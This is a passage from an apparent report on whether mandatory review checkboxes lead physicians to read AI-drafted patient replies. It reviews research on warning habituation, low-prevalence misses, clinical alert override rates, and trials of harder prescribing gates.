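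A review checkbox worded like a license agreement ("I confirm that I have reviewed and accept...") could set off the same reflex to click without reading. The remedy isn't obvious, because friendlier wording would also become familiar after a few weeks.

These experiments explain why people tick the box better than they explain why people don't read the draft. Habituation is a response to repetition, and the checkbox is identical every time, while each draft is new. But drafts from one language model can closely resemble each other, with the same opening thanks and the same closing advice to call the office. One study that Vance and colleagues review found that people remembered how they had answered earlier security warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk had changed. A physician who has approved thirty similar replies may assume the next one is similar too, though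 this extrapolates from warnings a few lines long.

Habit and calculation probably both play a part. Money changed what people did in Busse and colleagues' experiment, which fits calculation, but a red background or a politely worded button should make no difference to someone who is only calculating whether reading is worthwhile. The two may also reinforce each other. A physician might skip a few drafts because she is busy, find that nothing bad happens, and soon skip them out of habit.

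### Rare errors and missed targets

The cost model also treats d as fixed, so a physician who reads catches 60 percent of the errors however rare they are. Research on visual search suggests that the share caught falls when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported experiments in which people searched pictures for a target object, much as airport screeners search bags. Participants missed a much larger share of the targets when targets were rare than when they were common, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

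These people were looking, so this is different from deciding not to look. One explanation is that people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner. Another is that they come to want stronger evidence before they report a target.

If the effect applies to AI drafts, reviewers would also miss a larger share of the faulty ones as drafts improve. Suppose d falls from 0.6 to 0.4 when only 2 percent of drafts are faulty. A physician who conscientiously reads 1,000 drafts would then catch 8 of the 20 faulty ones instead of 12. Each reading would save her 0.48 minutes on average instead of 0.72, so she would also have less reason to be conscientious.

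How far the effect extends to reading is uncertain. Someone searching a picture can stop before looking at every part of it, while a physician who reads a reply to the end has at least looked at the wrong dose. The searcher also knows roughly what a knife looks like, but a wrong dose looks like a right one until the physician compares it with the chart. Still, both explanations could plausibly apply to reading. A physician could skim the second half of a reply, or let a slightly odd sentence pass because the drafts are nearly always fine.

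Busse and colleagues' experiment provides a little evidence from text. One group saw a single safe dialog before the first unsafe one, and about half of the later dialogs were unsafe. Another group saw 20 safe dialogs first, and only about one in 20 of the later ones was unsafe. The share of wrong choices was 16 percentage points higher in the second group. The low-prevalence effect would predict this difference, but the second group had also seen many more dialogs before the first unsafe one, so habituation could explain it equally well.

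### Warnings that people heeded

People don't click through everything. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt used Firefox and Chrome data to observe more than 25 million security warnings in ordinary use. Firefox users continued past only a tenth of the warnings about malicious software and phishing, and Chrome users continued past a quarter. Akhawe and Felt concluded that security warnings can work in practice and that designers should not give up on them.

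In both Firefox and Chrome, people continued past certificate warnings at about three times the rate for malware and phishing warnings. Firefox users continued past a third of certificate warnings and Chrome users past 70 percent, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*. That fits the cost model, since Herley had found four years earlier that certificate warnings were nearly always false alarms. The warnings' designs may also have differed, so false alarms may not be the whole explanation.

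The gap between the browsers suggests design matters a great deal, though the people who chose Firefox may also have been more cautious. Herley described how much work an earlier version, Firefox 3, required to get past a certificate warning. The user had to choose to add an exception, choose again on another page of warnings, fetch the certificate, view it and then confirm.

Extra clicks can discourage people from ignoring a browser warning, because those who heed it close the page and avoid the clicks. With a review checkbox, everyone who wants to send the draft has to make the same click, whether or not they have read it.

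A browser warning, like a clinical alert but unlike a review checkbox, identifies a specific problem, and the user can obey it without examining the website. Akhawe and Felt's results are therefore good evidence that people respond to a specific warning about a serious danger, but weak evidence that a checkbox will make people search a page of text.

The percentages also come from 2013 browser versions, which Google and Mozilla have since replaced many times. The broader finding, that people respond very differently to different warnings, is more likely to still hold.

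### Forcing people to look at the text

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested whether a gate could make people look at the important part of a dialog. They hired people on Mechanical Turk to try out online games, supposedly on other companies' websites. The last site was secretly the researchers' own, and it showed a fake Windows dialog asking for permission to install software. Some participants saw the publisher listed as "Microsoft Corporation," and others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation," which should have made them suspicious.

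The researchers showed different versions of the dialog to different people. In the version closest to a review checkbox, users saw a small pop-up with an instruction to look at the publisher's name, and they could dismiss it by clicking OK. Other versions blocked the install button until users did something more. The table shows the results for the suspicious publisher.

| What the user had to do before installing | Installed the software | Installed it and could not identify the publisher afterwards |
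|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 53 of 87 (61%) | 44 (51%) |
| Click OK on a request to look at the name | 53 of 97 (55%) | 45 (46%) |
| Swipe the cursor across the name | 31 of 86 (36%) | 22 (26%) |
| Wait five seconds while a highlight moved to the name | 30 of 96 (31%) | 14 (15%) |
| Retype the name | 31 of 96 (32%) | 8 (8%) |

The request to look, with its OK button, did very little. The difference between 61 and 55 percent is small enough to be chance. Of the 53 people who clicked OK and installed the software, 45 could not pick the publisher's name out of a list afterwards, almost exactly the same share as among those who had seen no request. This is probably the closest thing to a test of a bare acknowledgement in the research on warnings.

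The gates that demanded more did better, but not perfectly. The improvement from the swipe alone was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how often people installed the genuine software. Eight people typed "Miicr0s0ft," installed the software, and then could not identify the publisher. Another 23 knew what they had typed and installed it anyway, so a gate can get people to read the crucial words without getting them to act on them. In pilot tests, people who knowingly installed it often explained that their antivirus software would protect them.

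Stronger gates also put people off harmless requests. In a second experiment, a game asked for permission to use files on the participant's computer. When the request was harmless, 57 percent granted it in the ordinary dialog, compared with 23 percent of those who had to retype the permission and 24 percent of those who had to wait ten seconds. The groups facing stronger gates had only about 30 people each, but the drop is large. The equivalent in a clinic would be physicians abandoning good drafts.

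A third experiment tested whether these gates still worked after repetition. Participants repeatedly clicked "yes" on the same dialog for two and a half minutes, while one line of text counted how many they had dismissed. The line then changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early. With a plain dialog, 14 percent of participants followed the instruction the first time it appeared. With a more visible design, yellow text on black, only 15 percent did, compared with 58 percent for the swipe and 73 percent for retyping.

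That comparison favored the slower gates because the opening phase lasted a fixed time. The typical person with the plain dialog had seen it 54 times before the instruction appeared, while the typical person who had to retype the line had seen it only 6 times. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) corrected this by varying the number of repetitions. With a plain dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. More repetition did not cause this drop with the two gates that forced people to interact with the text.

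Five years later, Busse and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the original software, then ran their own version with money. The table gives the share of people who followed the new instruction the first time they saw it.

| Earlier showings of the dialog | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
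| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

In the original experiment, the swipe kept working after 20 showings. In the replication it lost 18 percentage points, and with about 90 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a fall that large. The swipe still did more than twice as well as the plain dialog after 20 showings. In the experiment with money, it also appeared to cancel most of the harm from the longer run of dialogs, but the confidence interval for that benefit was wide (3 to 26 percentage points). Forcing people to interact with the text seems to help even after repetition, but the claim that people don't get used to it looks too strong.

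Showing a dialog twenty times in a few minutes also doesn't reproduce a year of work well. Both teams used artificial tasks in which answering dialogs was the whole job, whereas a physician has to answer them while caring for patients. The dialogs were modeled on those in Windows around 2010, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to a modern drafting tool.

The biggest obstacle to using these gates on AI drafts is that the designer has to know in advance which text people should swipe across or retype. In an installation dialog, that text is the publisher's name, because any sign of danger will be there. In a 300-word reply, the wrong dose could be anywhere, and a physician who had to retype the whole draft might as well write her own. A designer could require the step only for the sentences most likely to do harm, such as those that mention a dose or a date. But that wouldn't help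 the physician notice missing advice, because there would be no sentence to swipe across or retype.

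## How often do clinicians override alerts, and does repetition make it worse?

Most of the experiments on warnings lasted minutes, and the participants had little else to do. Since about 2000, researchers have also studied how hospital clinicians respond to alerts that interrupt them as they prescribe, often using software logs that cover years of ordinary work.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, describe medication alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. When a physician ordered a drug, the software checked the order against the patient's record and current medications. If the order matched one of the software's rules, for instance because the patient was already taking the same drug, an alert appeared. The physician could then cancel, change or keep the order. Keeping it counted as an override,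 and the physician had to choose a reason from a list and could also type an explanation.

All of these alerts were soft stops. Like a tick in a review box, an override doesn't show whether the physician read anything.

### How high the rates are

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts, a range that many later papers quote. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009), a thesis that reprints the review, notes one exception, a hospital where clinicians overrode only 27 percent of alerts about serious overdoses. Van der Sijs began the research after physicians complained to her about useless alerts and admitted that they often overrode them without reading them.

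In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018), two pharmacy students watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in London. The abstract says that prescribers overrode 69 percent of 199 alerts, but the results section reports 77 overrides out of only 119 alerts, or 65 percent.

*Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* provides the most recent large count, covering alerts shown to Canadian hospital staff in 2023. Pharmacists saw more of these alerts than any other group. The table also includes alerts from an emergency department (*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*) and alerts about painkillers for patients who are genetically slow to break the drugs down (*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided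 nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*).

| Setting | Alerts counted | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Three London cardiology wards, 2016 | 119 | 65% |
| Two Riyadh hospitals, 2015 to 2017 | 4,446,730 | 95% |
| Canadian hospital staff, 2023 | 850,672 | 98% |
| An academic emergency department | 102,887 | 64% |
| Gene-based painkiller alerts, 2020 to 2024 | 2,361 | 37% |

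These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers counted alerts differently. The London students counted an alert only once if it reappeared during the same patient interaction. In Riyadh, a physician who combined several tablet strengths to make a 9-milligram dose of warfarin could set off several duplicate-drug alerts with a single decision. Such alerts made up 80 percent of the total there, and each inpatient order produced more than three alerts on average.

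Repeating an alert pushes the override rate up further. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) examined an alert at a Singapore hospital that asked physicians whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. If a physician dismissed the alert, it reappeared the next time she opened the record, so it appeared about 35 times per patient on average. Physicians dismissed 91 percent of these alerts. But a physician who dismisses an alert nine times and orders the catheter's removal on the tenth has an override rate of 90 percent, even though she dealt with the problem.

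### Are overrides mistakes?

An override rate, like an approval rate, means little unless you know how many alerts clinicians should have acted on. Researchers have to review patient charts to find that out.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overrides, most of which included this kind of check. In those studies, researchers typically wrote criteria for each type of alert based on guidelines and earlier studies. Pharmacists or physicians then read the patient's chart and decided whether the override met the criteria. For example, an override of an allergy alert might pass if the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction.

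| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate, lowest to highest study |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63% to 100% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 44% to 89% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 14% to 57% |
| Drugs risky for patients with weak kidneys | 12% to 88% |

(The review's abstract gives 27 percent as the low end for kidney alerts, but its own table includes a study with 12 percent.)

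Within each study, the reviewers agreed closely, with kappa scores (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) from 0.79 to 0.97. But reviewers who share a set of criteria can still disagree with another team. Two of the studies covered drug-interaction alerts in outpatient care from 2009 to 2011. One team judged 12 percent of overrides appropriate. The other, in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, judged 68 percent appropriate, even though it sampled from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Differences in the alerts may explain part of this gap, but the criteria probably matter too. Many teams accepted "will monitor" as a good reason, so an override could be judged appropriate because the physician stated a plan to monitor the patient.

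An alert can also be correctly triggered and still be useless. Alsaidan and colleagues had two pharmacists assess 307 overridden alerts from Riyadh. The pharmacists judged that 80 percent had been triggered correctly and that physicians were right to override 79 percent. For example, all 40 egg-allergy alerts in the sample had been triggered correctly, mostly for children's vaccines and for emulsions used in intravenous feeding, and the pharmacists agreed with 38 of the overrides.

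Other alerts are badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that reminds physicians to verify a new patient's home medications, a job they share with pharmacists. The alert appears if a physician opens the medication list before the pharmacist has finished, when the only useful response is to dismiss it.

So a high override rate often reflects poor alerts, not careless clinicians. It doesn't follow that clinicians catch the alerts that matter. The Riyadh figures allow a rough estimate. Out of every 100 alerts, physicians overrode about 95 and acted on about 5. The pharmacists sampled similar numbers of most alert types, so their ratings have to be weighted by how common each type was. On that basis about 87 percent of all overrides were appropriate, which leaves about 13 of the 95 that were not. Adding the 5 alerts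 that physicians acted on, at most 18 alerts deserved action:

share of deserving alerts acted on ≤ 5 / (5 + 13) ≈ 28 percent

The estimate depends heavily on the 37 duplicate-drug alerts in the sample. But even if only 6 of the 95 overrides had been wrong, physicians would have acted on fewer than half of the alerts that warranted action. Nearly nine in ten overrides were justified, but physicians still overrode most of the alerts that mattered.

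The rarest alerts were among those that physicians handled worst. The pharmacists agreed with only 16 of 37 overrides of "new drug allergy" alerts, which made up 0.03 percent of the total. At an American teaching hospital, reviewers judged only 2.2 percent of overrides of kidney-related alerts appropriate, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*. Poor relevance can explain those overrides only if clinicians had stopped distinguishing good alerts from bad ones.

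Few overrides seem to lead to harm. In the three studies van der Sijs found with data on this, 2.3 to 6 percent of overrides preceded an adverse event. One of these studies estimated that a different decision could have prevented the event in 0.8 percent of overrides, and another found no preventable events.

Clinicians also sometimes change or stop a drug after overriding an alert about it. In a *JAMIA* study reported by HealthExec, clinicians initially overrode 82 percent of 487 alerts but changed or stopped 47 percent of the drugs concerned within 24 hours. Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the alert. Reviewers judged 17 percent of the responses inappropriate.

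### The reasons clinicians enter

Requiring a reason for each override could make physicians think again, or at least show a pharmacist why they went ahead. In Riyadh, about four in five entries gave no explanation. Physicians selected "no overridden reason selected" for 38 percent of overrides and "physician approved override", which only restates that they overrode the alert, for another 43 percent.

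Clinicians typed something in 13,461 cases, or 0.3 percent of overrides, and 68 percent of those entries were nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh," which suggests that people can fill in a required field without writing anything meaningful.

Grizzle, Mahmood and Ko (2007) found in *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* that 53 percent of prescribers gave no clinical justification for their overrides. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that some of the options let prescribers defer to another person, who often couldn't see the reason. Many other options let prescribers report that the alert was inaccurate, which at least helps the hospital identify which rules to fix.

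Clinicians also often override alerts by promising to act later. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, the study of blood pressure alerts for kidney patients, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts. For 88 percent of those overrides, they chose one of three reasons: they would repeat the measurement, review the chart, or discuss it with the patient. Reviewing the chart later is an odd reason to dismiss an alert about something in the chart, but a physician in the middle of a visit may well intend to do it.

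Only the chart shows whether clinicians do what they said they would when they overrode an alert. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* followed 154 patients after physicians had overridden alerts about a heart-rhythm risk. The finding in its title, that the alerts lead to monitoring, is encouraging. In the study that HealthExec reports, clinicians stopped or changed many drugs that they had officially decided to keep, so the charts did not match the recorded responses.

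Some required entries also create badly timed alerts. Prescribers in London had to enter a review date for each antibiotic. Some told Bell, Garfield and colleagues that the usual practice was to enter the day of prescribing, so the reminder to review the drug appeared at the wrong time and people overrode it.

Another London alert, about blood clot risk, blocked every new prescription until the prescriber either completed an assessment or pressed an override button and gave a reason. One doctor described "clicking without sometimes looking" while entering many drugs. The doctor had once forgotten to press the override button, and realized only when a colleague asked why nobody had prescribed the patient's potassium.

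### Is it the number, the repetition or the relevance?

People blame high override rates on alert fatigue, which they attribute to too many alerts, repeated alerts, or irrelevant alerts. A hospital could address the first by limiting the total number of alerts, the second by suppressing or redesigning repeats, and the third by writing better rules.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate these causes. They analyzed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years. The reminders were for recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening.

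With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 16 percent of them, while those who received fewer accepted 27 percent. The number of patients and visits made no difference, so being busy in general doesn't seem to be the cause. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, an 18-month study of a hospital where doctors overrode 62 percent of alerts, also found that override rates rose more among doctors who received more alerts.

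Comparisons between hospitals are less clear. Van der Sijs saw no relationship across studies between the volume of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode, although she had few studies to compare.

Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. Acceptance fell by 10 percent for each increase of five percentage points in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. Clinicians overrode 88 percent of repeats when they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52 percent when they had accepted it.

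These results may overstate the effect of repetition. An ignored reminder is probably more likely to come back, so low acceptance may cause repeats as well as result from them. A clinician who had a good reason to decline a reminder in March may also still have that reason in June.

If people simply wear out, they should respond well to a new alert and then gradually stop. Ancker and colleagues tested this with six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. Only one showed an early peak followed by a decline. It was a flu vaccine reminder, and patients who came in late in the season had probably already had the vaccine elsewhere. (The drug alerts couldn't tell them much about fatigue, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them to begin with.)

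Other evidence is mixed. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that the response rate for alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. At two large medical centers, the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. However, the override rate for the gene-based painkiller alerts stayed between 34 and 40 percent for five years.

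Baysari and colleagues (2017), in *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, suggest that when clinicians face a heavy load of alerts, the appearance of the box triggers the click with little conscious thought. They argue that people have misread override rates from the start by treating them as a measure of alert quality, which assumes that clinicians read an alert and then decide it is irrelevant.

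Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this habit in the catheter alerts. Physicians dismissed 72.5 percent of the alerts in under three seconds and 13 percent in under one second, hardly enough time to read anything. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at a physician's first alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth. Senior physicians were about as quick as interns.

They also calculated a "habit strength" for each physician, starting at 0 and changing after every alert:

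new H = H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 if she acted on it, H is the strength of the habit, and α sets how fast it forms. With α at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise H from 0 to about 0.65. When H was one standard deviation higher, the odds of the physician dismissing the next alert were 64 to 81 percent higher.

This fits the habit theory but doesn't prove it, because H is only a running average of what the physician did before. A physician who decided on Monday that a patient needed his catheter would have dismissed the alert for the same good reason on Tuesday and Wednesday. The falling response times have a similar explanation, since a familiar alert takes less than six seconds to recognize. It is harder to explain as careful judgment why physicians mostly didn't give a reason for keeping the catheter, when doing so would have stopped the alert for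 good.

Ancker and colleagues couldn't review more than a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative ones. Their repetition result may therefore be about relevance. An alert can also be relevant at one moment and not at another. Prescribers overrode the London clot-risk alert 14 times out of 15 when it appeared during ward rounds, but only 6 times out of 19 at other times. The wording was the same, but junior doctors on the round had no time for an assessment they normally did in the afternoon. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* made the same complaint about an alert that appears on opening a chart: "updating the resuscitation right then is not a priority."

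The painkiller alerts give the clearest sign that clinicians take the patient into account. Clinicians overrode 60 percent of these alerts for patients who had used the drugs before but only 4 percent (37 of 949) for other patients, a difference that clicking by reflex would not produce.

Relevance probably matters more than number or repetition, because clinicians who keep getting irrelevant alerts have a reason to stop reading them. The number of alerts and their repetition then strengthen that habit. But Ancker and colleagues only observed ordinary practice, where the three problems can easily occur together, so their data can't fully separate the effects.

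### What happened when hospitals cut alerts

An override rate can fall without clinicians paying more attention to alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that retired irrelevant alerts, after which its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent. Suppose the pharmacists had received 1,000 alerts and overridden 930. If the hospital removed 500 alerts that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86 percent, even if they responded to each remaining alert as they had before.

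A better test is whether prescribing improves. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, ran a randomized trial with 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. All nine units eventually switched to a system that gave alerts only for high-risk drug combinations, and an independent researcher randomized the order of the switches.

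Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations before the switch and 26.2 afterward. After adjusting for differences between patients and units, the researchers found a 12 percent reduction (confidence interval 5 to 18 percent). Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, also credit the trial with shorter stays in intensive care. Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* adds that staff monitored patients better when they couldn't avoid a risky combination.

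Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. The other four went from none to a few good ones, so part of the benefit may have come from adding alerts. The trial is good evidence for using a short list of relevant alerts, but weaker evidence that cutting a long list restores clinicians' attention to the alerts that remain.

Other research also supports making alerts relevant. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* found moderately strong evidence linking improved or targeted systems to fewer errors. Of the 69 studies in the 2025 review, 58 reported better prescribing with alerts of various kinds, so alerts can help even if clinicians override most of them. Randomized trials found a benefit less often (8 of 13) than the other studies did (50 of 56). Most of the 69 studies failed the review's quality criteria.

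Choosing which alerts to remove is difficult. Van der Sijs and Aarts, in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found that turning off interaction alerts across a whole hospital was problematic because physicians differed in what they knew about drugs and departments differed in what they routinely monitored. For example, a kidney specialist may not need an alert that could save a surgeon's patient. Such differences may explain a finding in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, a review of 39 studies. Matching alerts to the roles of pharmacists and prescribers was the only common alternative to an ordinary pop-up that appeared to raise acceptance. The other alternatives included ranking alerts by risk.

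More information doesn't necessarily help. When van der Sijs added a level of seriousness to alert text, physicians were better informed but overrode more alerts.

### What carries over to a checkbox on every draft

A review checkbox is probably relevant less often than the alerts in Riyadh were. By the estimate above, up to 18 of every 100 alerts there deserved action. If 2 percent of AI drafts contain an error that matters, only 2 of every 100 checkboxes appear on a draft that needs correcting. A physician who ticks the other 98 has done nothing wrong, but she learns very little from them about when to look closely.

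The findings on repetition apply less directly to AI drafts. Ancker's repeated alerts concerned the same patient, so the clinician had often already considered the question, whereas each AI draft is new. The time physicians spent on the catheter alert is a better guide to how long they will take to tick the checkbox, which will probably be a second or two once they are used to it. It doesn't indicate how long they will spend on the draft first.

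Judging by the Riyadh entries, a required field for physicians to record what they had checked would probably collect mostly stock phrases. A hospital could learn more by reviewing a sample of charts.

The Dutch remedy is hard to copy. Bakker and colleagues could list the dangerous drug combinations in advance, but nobody can list every way a drafted reply might be wrong. A hospital could show the checkbox only on drafts that mention a dose or a new symptom. Physicians would then see fewer boxes, and each would be better justified, but some might assume that a draft without a box is safe.

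A checkbox may also affect how clinicians respond to alerts outside the drafting tool. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* warns that fatigue from one type of alert can make clinicians less responsive to others, so forty extra boxes a day might lead a physician to miss an allergy alert. The New York data are mixed. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they got more reminders, but those who got more drug alerts accepted more reminders, possibly because they had sicker patients. A hospital that introduces a checkbox could look for this effect by comparing how its physicians respond to serious drug alerts before and after.

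## Does a gate that is harder to pass change what clinicians do?

If physicians tick the review box within a second or two, a hospital could make it harder to get past by requiring a reason or holding the message until someone else releases it. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested both ideas on drug orders in two trials that began in August 2006 at the same two hospitals, probably with many of the same clinicians. Requiring an answer made no measurable difference, but blocking the order made a large one. An ethics board ended the blocking trial early because patients were waiting for drugs they needed.

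### An alert that demands an answer

Both trials involved warfarin, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, especially when taken with certain other drugs. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) studied orders that combined warfarin with a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), the class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts and followed them for sixteen months.

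The control group saw the commercial ordering software's passive alert, a message box warning against the combination. The other group saw a customized alert that required them to enter a specific "reason for override," according to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*. The researchers expected that having to pause and enter a reason would make prescribers significantly less likely to go ahead.

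Requiring clinicians to answer the alert did not clearly change what they ordered. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug that had set off the alert. Clinicians who had to answer gave the desired response to 114 of 464 alerts (25 percent), compared with 154 of 560 (28 percent) for those who saw only the message. After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 22 percent higher with the required answer (95 percent confidence interval, 31 percent lower to 116 percent higher).

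That interval is wide, so the trial can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. It covers about 15 to 35 desired responses per 100 alerts, given the control group's rate of 28 percent. At the most favorable end, requiring an answer would have changed about 8 more orders per 100, and clinicians would still have gone ahead with nearly two thirds of the orders that triggered alerts.

Of the clinical trials described here, this one comes closest to testing a mandatory acknowledgement. Its two alerts differ roughly as a review checkbox differs from the disclaimer Medbridge shows beside its suggested replies. The customized alert was arguably more likely than a checkbox to change what clinicians do, because it named a particular danger. It also prompted them for a reason, whereas a checkbox needs only a tick.

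Prescribing both drugs despite the alert doesn't prove that a clinician ignored it, though, because some patients may have needed both. The trial also had no group without an alert, so it shows that requiring an answer added little to the message, but it can't show whether the message itself was useful.

### A gate that blocks the order

The other trial tested a much stronger gate, on orders that combined warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In a Penn Medicine news release, Strom described this as one of the "very, very few" drug interactions that research had shown to matter.

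HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, which includes an interview with Strom, describes how the block worked. When a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both together, she saw a pop-up message that the system could not process the order because of a significant potential interaction. She could get past it by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems, or by leaving the ordering system and telephoning the pharmacist. Because of these options, the researchers called it a "nearly" hard stop. The telephone call fits this report's definition of a hard stop, but a clinician could make the pneumonia entry without involving anyone else.

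The researchers randomly assigned half of the 1,981 clinicians to the block and left the other half with the hospitals' usual practice. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) describes the comparison as a less stringent warning, but Penn Medicine and the registry record on MedPath both say the control group got a pharmacist's intervention. Whenever a clinician in this group ordered the two drugs together, a pharmacist phoned to recommend against it.

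| | NSAID trial | Hard-stop trial |
|---|---|---|
| What the gate required | An answer, with a reason | A specific reason for the antibiotic, or a call to the pharmacist |
| What the control group got | A passive message | A call from the pharmacist |
| Desired responses with the gate | 114 of 464 (25%) | 111 of 194 (57.2%) |
| Desired responses in the control group | 154 of 560 (28%) | 20 of 148 (13.5%) |
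| Adjusted odds ratio for an undesired response | 1.22 (0.69 to 2.16) | 0.12 (0.045 to 0.33) |

The block cut the odds of an undesired response by 88 percent. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, even though the confidence interval is fairly wide.

The researchers' way of counting may have made the block look somewhat more effective than it was. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. If a pharmacist phoned a control clinician half an hour later and persuaded her to cancel, the count would probably have missed the cancellation. A blocked clinician who reordered the drug after eleven minutes would have counted as a success.

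The block also failed often. Clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes after 83 of the 194 alerts, and 78 of those reorders were for warfarin.

The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. Two patients in the blocked group had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and The People's Pharmacy's *Safer Prescribing Still Elusive* reports that some patients went without crucial medication for up to three days. Accounts differ on whether this amounted to harm. The researchers described clinically important delays for patients who needed the drugs immediately. Penn Medicine says the delays harmed none of the four patients, but Strom told HealthExec that the intervention "later caused harm." Both statements could be true if Strom was referring to going without a needed drug and Penn Medicine to lasting injury.

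Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2 percent. At the control group's rate, the blocked clinicians would have given the desired response about 26 times instead of 111, so the block prevented roughly 85 orders. That is one known delay for about every 21 orders prevented. Whether the benefit outweighs the delays depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, which the trial was not designed to measure.

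According to Penn Medicine, the ethics board at first rejected the study because its members thought the block would so obviously work that leaving the control group without it was unethical. They allowed the trial on the condition that someone monitor it for harm, and the registry record lists delayed antibiotic treatment and accidental loss of warfarin among the outcomes the researchers planned to check. A hospital that installed the same block as a routine upgrade, without such monitoring, might never have connected delayed doses with the block.

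### Why a changed order doesn't show closer reading

In both trials the researchers measured what clinicians ordered, but not whether they read the alert or thought again about the patient. If a clinician left out the second drug, that counted as a desired response whether the alert had persuaded her or the software wouldn't accept the order and she had other patients to see.

The treatment delays suggest that the second explanation accounts for at least a few of the changed orders. Bell and colleagues quote a passage from the trial report in which the researchers describe "inadvertent warfarin discontinuation." The gate changed these patients' treatment, evidently without their clinicians having weighed the bleeding risk and decided to stop the drug.

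A small addition to the cost model from earlier shows how this can happen. Let b be what a clinician expects to gain, for her patient and herself, by placing an order, and let g be the effort of getting past the gate. She goes ahead when

b > g

If the hospital replaces a click with a telephone call, g rises, and clinicians drop the orders they care about least. Those will often be the orders patients need least, so a harder gate can improve prescribing even if nobody reads the alert. But b is only the clinician's estimate, and if she underestimates how badly a patient needs the antibiotic, a higher g will also stop that order.

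Making the gate harder to pass works on drug orders because the software has already found a suspicious combination, and leaving out one of the drugs is often the right response. During the trial, alerts appeared on about 5 percent of prescriptions for these two drugs (437 of 8,826). The software has no similar rule for flagging AI-drafted messages. If a hospital required a colleague to release every draft, and 2 percent of drafts contained an error that mattered, the requirement would delay 980 sound replies for every 20 faulty ones.

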